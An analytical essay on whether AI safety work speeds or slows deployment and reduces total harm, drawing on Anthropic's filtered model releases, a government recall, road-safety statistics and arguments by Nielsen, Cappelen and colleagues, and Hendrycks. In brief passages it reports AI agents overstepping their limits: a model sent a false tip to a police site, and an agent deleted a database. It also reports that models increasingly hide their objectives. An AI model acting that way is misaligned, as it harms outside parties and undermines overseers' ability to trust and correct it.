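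Anthropic's safeguards determined who could use its model and for what. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. The same happens when someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model. Mythos 5 users get the model without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters.

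Anthropic says the filters are triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions. The weapons filters would interrupt about 1 per cent of 20-query conversations if every query carried the same small risk. Individual customers' rates could differ widely from these averages. A novelist may never trigger the filters, while a biologist could trigger them all day, because Fable passes most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. Anthropic says it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A robotaxi company similarly accepts limits on its service in order to launch sooner when it starts by operating only in good weather.

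Whether this safety work sped up or slowed deployment depends on what Anthropic would have done without the filters. If it would have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, safety work delayed public access by about two months. If it would have kept such models for selected customers, the filters made public access possible. Anthropic's own account supports the second possibility, but the company may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April. Even in June it was unsure whether it could meet demand, and planned to take Fable out of its subscription plans after two weeks.

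The arrangement has lasted. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the same split.

### Nineteen days off the market

On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Under the order, the scheme is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump had delayed an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China.

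Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

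The government believed it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In a reply quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic said the risks were no different from those of models already on sale and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw. The company got permission to restore both models on July 1.

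Nineteen days is short compared with the 14 months Cruise went without driverless fares, but the episode shows how little safety work can achieve when nobody has said how much is enough. Anthropic admits it probably can't make filters that nobody will ever get past, and aims instead to make getting past them slow and expensive. A demand for perfect filters will never be met, and a government that accepts very good ones has to define "very good". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal, that the United States has no coherent legal framework for making this decision. Approval times for medical devices fell once the FDA published clear guidelines, and AI developers would probably benefit from clear guidelines too.

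The government had also never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that the directive amounted to the compulsory approval that the executive order had disclaimed. Strictly speaking, the directive was a recall, since Fable was already on sale, but a company that fears a recall has a good reason to seek approval before release. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a Lawfare article in October described the result as a licensing system in practice.

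### Limits the Pentagon wouldn't accept

Anthropic had already lost a large customer by refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reports.

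Anthropic sued over the supply-chain label. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Anthropic clearly lost business by refusing, but it's much less clear that the refusal slowed the military's use of AI, because the department said it would use several suppliers instead. When customers can easily switch, a limit that only one developer imposes may shift sales to competitors more than it delays deployment. But switching takes time, and customers would find it much harder to avoid a limit that every capable developer imposed.

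### Harm in testing and in use

Safety problems can also slow the work that comes before a release. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

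Testing agents on an imitation of the internet protects outsiders, but it makes some of the tests less realistic. Customers will use the agents on the real internet, where they may make mistakes that the imitation did not provoke. Anthropic can delay deployment to build better imitations, or it can release its models with less evidence about how they behave online, which could lead to accidents and suspensions later.

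Character.AI shows how harm to users can damage a company. Investors once valued the company, whose customers chat with invented characters, at more than $1 billion. Families sued it over the deaths of underage users, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy. The winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million and still needs a court's approval.

The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of Character.AI's failure. Google had hired its founders in 2024, general-purpose chatbots had become strong competitors, and it must have lost users by stopping under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025. It is still the clearest case of an AI company failing after serious harm to its customers. The service may survive, since the company says the buyer will keep it running without the accounts of users under 18. As with Cruise, the company bore the penalty, and other developers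 kept selling chatbots.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, says the new version replaces the binding commitment with safety goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

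OpenAI made a similar change earlier, in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

Kaplan's reasoning fits Gan's model of the AI race, in which a company achieves much less by slowing down alone. But a promise that depends on what rivals do is weakest when competition is most dangerous. Suppose three developers each promise to keep their safeguards unless a rival drops its own. If one breaks its promise, the other two can drop their safeguards without breaking theirs.

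Two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, although no binding commitment required it to. The company may have feared harm, lawsuits or the government's reaction. Whatever the reason, its written policy seems a poor guide to how cautious it will be.

Anthropic now argues for rules that would bind every developer. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. It also doesn't support every proposed rule. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that it opposed a California safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed a much weaker one. According to Politico, it has been circulating a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing more than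 50 people. Anthropic may sincerely want its competitors to be careful and still prefer rules that it can easily meet.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering. Its risk warnings take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan, and describe safety as both an expense and a necessity for the business.

The expense comes partly from regulation. In passages that Lansing reproduces, Anthropic says that rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors" and that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, also highlights the company's warning that its public positions on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action".

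If regulators do punish openness, developers will learn to publish less. Cruise, by contrast, lost its permit partly because it didn't tell officials what its car had done. The difference may be that Cruise withheld facts about an accident that officials were already investigating, while Anthropic volunteers information that others might never have looked for. Requiring every developer to disclose the same things would remove the disadvantage of being open.

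Carelessness about safety could also be expensive. Anthropic warns that any safety incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage its business, even if it wasn't at fault, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. It adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". If so, the evidence needed for a release could become more expensive or less reliable as models improve.

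Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as a selling point on its cover, saying that the company's legal structure is consistent with its commitment to safety and responsibility. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. However, the founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz says that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

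These warnings are weak evidence of what safety work costs or earns a company. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because investors might sue over one they left out, and Anthropic doesn't say how likely each is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic looks more like a normal business. Investors still bought about $81 billion of shares the following month, according to the Associated Press.

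### Does a reputation for safety sell?

A Fortune profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". The claim is plausible, because businesses worry about chatbots that leak secrets or insult customers. But no public data seem to separate the effect of Anthropic's reputation on sales from the effect of its models' quality. A company might choose Claude because it trusts Anthropic or because Claude writes better code.

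Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that quality matters more than reputation, at least in the short run. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent over the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz mainly blames the models, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If customers stayed mainly because of Anthropic's reputation, a few disappointing models shouldn't have mattered so much. The June shutdown can't easily explain the slowdown. Nearly all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, so it would have made third-quarter growth look faster, unless it put customers off afterwards.

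Mowshowitz also mentions that, as one of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days to investigate attacks. Business customers can't opt out, though some may have promised their own clients that no outside company would store the clients' data. The rule protects people an attacker might harm, but a bank or law firm may see it as a security risk.

The dispute with the Pentagon is another reason to doubt a simple link between safety and sales. Anthropic warns in its filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Other customers may have admired the company for refusing, but nobody has published a count of either group.

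Researchers could measure the effect of reputation directly by showing corporate buyers several unnamed models with the same test scores and prices, randomly varying the developers' safety records, and seeing which models the buyers choose. But buyers might favor safety more in an experiment than they would when spending their company's money.

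## If safety work speeds deployment, does total harm fall?

Making a system safer reduces total harm unless people respond by using it much more. Even then, harm can fall if the system replaces something more dangerous, such as when a driverless car replaces a less safe human driver. The effect is harder to judge for advanced AI, because safety work may lead companies to build more powerful systems sooner, and a failure of those systems could do far more damage.

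### Lower risk, more use

Total harm is the risk per use multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose companies give an AI agent 1 million jobs a year. If it makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000, it makes 1,000 harmful mistakes a year. If its developer then halves the error rate and companies respond by giving it 3 million jobs a year, it makes 1,500, and total harm rises by half.

A 1 per cent fall in risk reduces total harm only if it raises use by less than about 1 per cent. If the risk halves, use must grow by less than 100 per cent for total harm to fall.

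American roads provide examples of both outcomes. The early figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The 1975 figures come from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Trends Table 6. All Motor Vehicle Fatal Crash Statistics, 1975-2019*, and the 2025 figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026).

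| Year | Miles driven | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 100 million | 36 | 36.0 |
| 1904 | 750 million | 172 | 22.9 |
| 1975 | 1.33 trillion | 44,525 | 3.35 |
| 2025 | 3.33 trillion | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Between 1900 and 1904, US road deaths per mile driven fell by more than a third, but total deaths nearly quintupled because people drove much more. Between 1975 and 2025, deaths per mile fell by 67 per cent, but total deaths fell by only 18 per cent. If Americans had driven no more in 2025 than in 1975, about 14,600 people would have died instead of 36,640.

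These figures don't show that safety caused the extra driving, because cars also became cheaper and better after 1900 and the population grew by more than half after 1975. But the figures do show how much the choice of measure matters. *Evaluating Safety and Health Impacts*, from the Canadian transport research institute VTPI, points out that a road safety programme can look successful when measured per mile but much less so per person, because people travel more.

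### What does the new system replace?

The total also has to allow for the harm that would have happened anyway. If a new system has a risk of *r* per use, the old one has a risk of *h*, and a share *s* of the new system's *N* uses replace the old one, the change in total harm is

N × (r − sh)

Total harm falls when *s*, the share of autonomous miles that replace human driving, is greater than *r*/*h*, the autonomous crash rate divided by the human one. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates 3.77 for human drivers, so its cars reduce total harm if at least 18 per cent of their miles replace human driving. But almost half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger and so replace no human driving, which means that about a third of its passenger miles have to. Waymo probably exceeds that share easily, though some of its riders would otherwise have walked or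 taken a bus.

A robotaxi can be safer per mile than a human driver and still add to the number of crashes, because it also drives without passengers. If it were 10 per cent safer but 48 per cent of its miles were empty, it would have about 3.4 injury crashes for every million miles it drove with passengers. Those passengers would have had about 2 if they had made the same trips in their own cars. The difference would be smaller if they would otherwise have taken ordinary taxis, which also drive around empty.

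Some increases in harm are worth accepting. If a self-driving car lets a blind person travel alone, the extra trips add a little to the crash total, but few people would want to prevent those trips.

Nobody has good figures for how much harm AI agents prevent by taking over work from people. In Choi's model, better containment can raise a company's total expected losses by leading it to use far more AI. But the model doesn't subtract the mistakes and security breaches that employees would have caused doing the same work, so the true increase could be smaller.

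### Did seat belts make people drive worse?

People can also respond to a safety measure by taking more risk each time they use a product, which is called risk compensation. In the best-known study of it, from 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices, including seat belts, that the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s.

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) explains that Peltzman thought drivers had a "demand for risk". Driving fast saves time but makes a crash more likely. In this view, if a seat belt makes crashes less deadly, driving fast is less dangerous for the driver, so the driver goes faster.

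Engineering studies at the time implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required safety devices. But if drivers had 20 per cent more crashes because they felt safer, as many people in cars would die as without the devices. More pedestrians would die too, because cars would hit more of them and the devices don't protect them. Peltzman concluded that the rules hadn't reduced total deaths, because more pedestrian deaths had offset the lives saved in cars.

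Other researchers soon challenged this. Robertson used the same approach, but allowed for motorcycles and removed some misleading measures, and found that the rules had saved lives. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some risk compensation but thought the direct benefits of the devices "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, used richer data and found little or none.

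States introduced seat belt laws at different times, which later allowed a better test because researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) added 22 years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists didn't change in most versions of the analysis. They rose in a few, including some that gave more weight to populous states, so a small increase remains possible.

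In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that researchers still underestimate risk compensation. Studies based on crash tests or police reports find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while those that compare death rates across whole states find about 10 per cent. They blame the gap partly on studies that look only at crashes, which can't show whether belts lead people to crash more often. Careful people are also more likely to wear belts, so some of the reduction attributed to belts is due to the wearers' caution.

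A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that a seat belt law changes only some people's behaviour. If belts halve a person's risk of death and a law raises belt use from 50 to 65 per cent, deaths fall by only 10 per cent. But this can't explain the whole gap, since Cohen and Einav used data on how many people actually wore belts and still got a lower figure than the government's.

In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says it never meant people shouldn't wear seat belts. The remaining debate is over how much of each safety device's benefit is lost to riskier driving. For seat belts, the loss seems to have been partial at most. Maheshri and Winston mention earlier research by Winston and others in which riskier driving appeared to cancel out the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes,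 so the loss probably differs between devices.

When a driverless car becomes safer, its passengers can travel more, but they can't choose to drive faster. The company operating the system can take more risk instead. A robotaxi company could use better software to start driving in fog, and a factory could run a robot faster after fitting it with better brakes. Regulators can limit the risks companies take more easily than they can limit how millions of people drive, because there are few companies and their software records what it does.

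### When alignment makes AI sell

The total-harm formula assumes that the damage from each failure stays about the same. More powerful AI could do more damage per failure, and some people think safety work helps companies build it sooner.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it speeds up AI by making it more attractive to customers, easier to build products on, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments. Nielsen thinks the public would hardly have noticed ChatGPT if it had behaved like Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to say terrible things. Nielsen also compares alignment to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so the mechanism makes them worth building.

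This would matter less if alignment removed the danger, but Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that AI gives people, whether or not they stay in control of the AI. An AI that could design new medicines could also help someone design a virus. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but others can remove that training or build a model without it. Nielsen cites research by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely downloadable model far more helpful for creating pandemic viruses. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent this kind of tampering, but it can't stop other developers from copying its ideas.

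Suppose advanced AI brings a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of it and a 10 per cent chance of one in which someone uses it as a weapon. Alignment work halves the first risk to 5 per cent. But it brings the AI forward by several years, so governments have less time to prepare, and the second risk rises to 16 per cent. The total goes from 20 to 21 per cent. If the second risk had risen only to 12 per cent, the total would have fallen to 17. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people who agree that alignment work has both effects can disagree about whether it lowers the total risk.

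Some AI safety researchers argue more broadly that advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI sooner. Companies quickly use any better way of controlling a model to improve their products and their own programming tools. An AI that reliably follows instructions can help build its successor, and a method for understanding how a model works can help developers improve it. But getting powerful AI sooner isn't always more dangerous, because if it arrives later, developers may have far more computing power available, and AI could then improve too suddenly for anyone to react.

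Safety work can also do harm by making a system just safe enough to release. For example, a developer might release an AI only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, it would keep the AI in the laboratory. If safety work reduced the chance to 4 per cent, the developer would release the AI, and the risk to the public would rise from zero to 4 per cent. Many people would consider 4 per cent far too high, but the developer would accept it because it gets the profits and bears only a small part of the risk.

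Training on human feedback is the best evidence for Nielsen's view, since it helped turn a clumsy text predictor into ChatGPT. It's harder to say how much time it saved, because training on written examples alone also teaches a model to follow instructions, and another company might have released a popular chatbot within a year or two without it. The evidence from companies that use AI agents is less favourable to Nielsen's view. Many of them already use agents with too much access, so better safeguards may not speed up deployment much.

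Nielsen describes being torn about alignment work and doesn't conclude that everyone should stop doing it. Researchers who avoid practical work can't easily test their ideas, and without practical work people may never learn to build safe AI. But Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and hopes to be wrong.

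### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could make an AI disaster worse even if they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. A fall now might break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so she is better off without the chalk.

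One argument is that each AI safety measure may postpone the first serious failure until the AI is more powerful. A failure here means an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The argument has four premises, and each can be denied.

| Premise | The climber | AI | A way to deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | She will fall | A safety failure will occur | Safety may improve faster than the danger grows |
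| Getting worse | The higher she is expected to be when she first falls, the worse the expected outcome | The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome | Other measures may limit the damage, or later failures may matter more than the first |
| Comparison | Chalk raises the expected height of her first fall | Safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure | Developers may build more powerful AI whether or not it is safe |
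| Common decency | You shouldn't do what you expect to make things worse | The same | Leaving people unprotected may be wrong even if it reduces harm later |

The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. Robotaxis mostly don't either, although a faulty update would do more damage if safety work had helped the fleet grow.

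Failure isn't certain if safety improves quickly enough. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous failure this year, and the chance halves every year after that. The chance that it ever fails is only about 19 per cent. But if the damage from a failure also doubles every year, each year adds nearly as much expected harm as the one before. To limit total expected harm, safety has to improve faster than the potential damage grows.

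Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety work can keep total harm down, because safety measures depend on people, rules and equipment that are never perfectly reliable. Preventing all harm also takes precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. If AI helps with safety, its ability to protect people might, on average, keep pace with its ability to hurt them, but a brief lapse could still be disastrous.

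Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, are more hopeful about gradual improvement. They count reliability in "nines", so a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has two nines and one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has three. Each extra nine makes a failure ten times less likely and, in a simple model, makes the average time before a catastrophe ten times as long. Cappelen and colleagues think a longer wait gives the AI more time to become powerful. But once an AI could kill everyone, further delay doesn't increase the number of people it could kill, and it lets everyone live longer. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI might do something even worse than kill us.

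Some safety measures reduce the damage when a system fails, such as running an AI agent in a sandbox or limiting how many cars get new software. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures like these, unless the measures encourage companies to develop more powerful AI faster. They doubt that any measure of this kind would reduce the damage enough if a very powerful AI failed.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss whether a small early disaster would prevent a bigger one. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, because the terrorist then starts with the town, but it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Someone who considered only the first attack would let the village be destroyed without saving anyone else. Cappelen and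 colleagues reply that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself.

That could easily be enough to justify their conclusion. Suppose an AI without a certain safety measure will soon kill 10,000 people, and a later version will kill a million unless something prevents it, whether or not the earlier one had the measure. If the early disaster has more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing the later one, withholding the measure reduces expected deaths. But safety work can also prevent the later disaster, by teaching developers how AI fails or giving governments time to act. If the work is as likely to prevent it as the early disaster is, withholding the measure causes 10,000 more deaths for no benefit. So the argument depends on whether people would learn much more from a disaster than from the work that would have prevented it.

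Past accidents suggest that people usually fix the particular fault and carry on. Replit kept selling its agent after it deleted a database, and Waymo kept growing after Cruise closed. An accident that killed 10,000 people would presumably lead to a much stronger response. But that response might be the wrong one, and people may learn little from a weak AI's failure about how a powerful one would fail.

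The assumption that developers would hold back without safety work looks weakest when they are racing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened promises to hold back dangerous models, citing what their rivals might do. If companies will build more powerful AI anyway, withholding safety work makes that AI less safe and may cause harm sooner. The assumption is more plausible for work that an AI needs to be useful at all, as GPT-3 needed training to follow instructions.

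### Choosing which safety work to do

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure how their work affects both safety and general capability, and favour work that improves safety more than capability. Suppose one technique raises a model's safety score and its capability by 20 per cent each, while another raises safety by 10 per cent and leaves capability unchanged. The second is the clearer gain, because the first might do more good but might also bring dangerous AI closer.

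Their main example is anomaly detection, the ability to recognise an input unlike anything the model saw in training. Models that classify ordinary photographs better also tend to detect anomalies better. But some methods improve anomaly detection without making classification much more accurate, so researchers can work on the safety problem separately.

Making a model more truthful can mean teaching it more facts, which also makes it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather researchers teach models to say what they believe and to be confident only when they are likely to be right. They are wary of training models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

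One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study the most serious dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of useful problems don't require them, and that other people will build such models anyway. They also reject the idea that a well-meaning company should race to build powerful AI first, since they doubt it could keep a big lead. They are more concerned that safety work will create false confidence and lead companies to release models too early. In 2022 they thought this was mostly a future problem, because many companies had no credible safety work to be confident about.

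Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal doesn't account for techniques that speed up deployment without making a model more capable. Anthropic's filters made Claude Fable 5 refuse to use some of its abilities, so they would have scored well on their test. But the filters also let Anthropic sell the model to the public. Researchers who want to avoid speeding up AI would have to estimate a technique's effect on sales and permits as well as on test scores, which is much harder.

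Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or helps the rest of society govern AI and defend itself. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder for someone to build a virus that an AI has designed, and does little to help anyone sell AI. Nielsen expects such work to be less well paid and less prestigious than work on AI models, at least in the short term.
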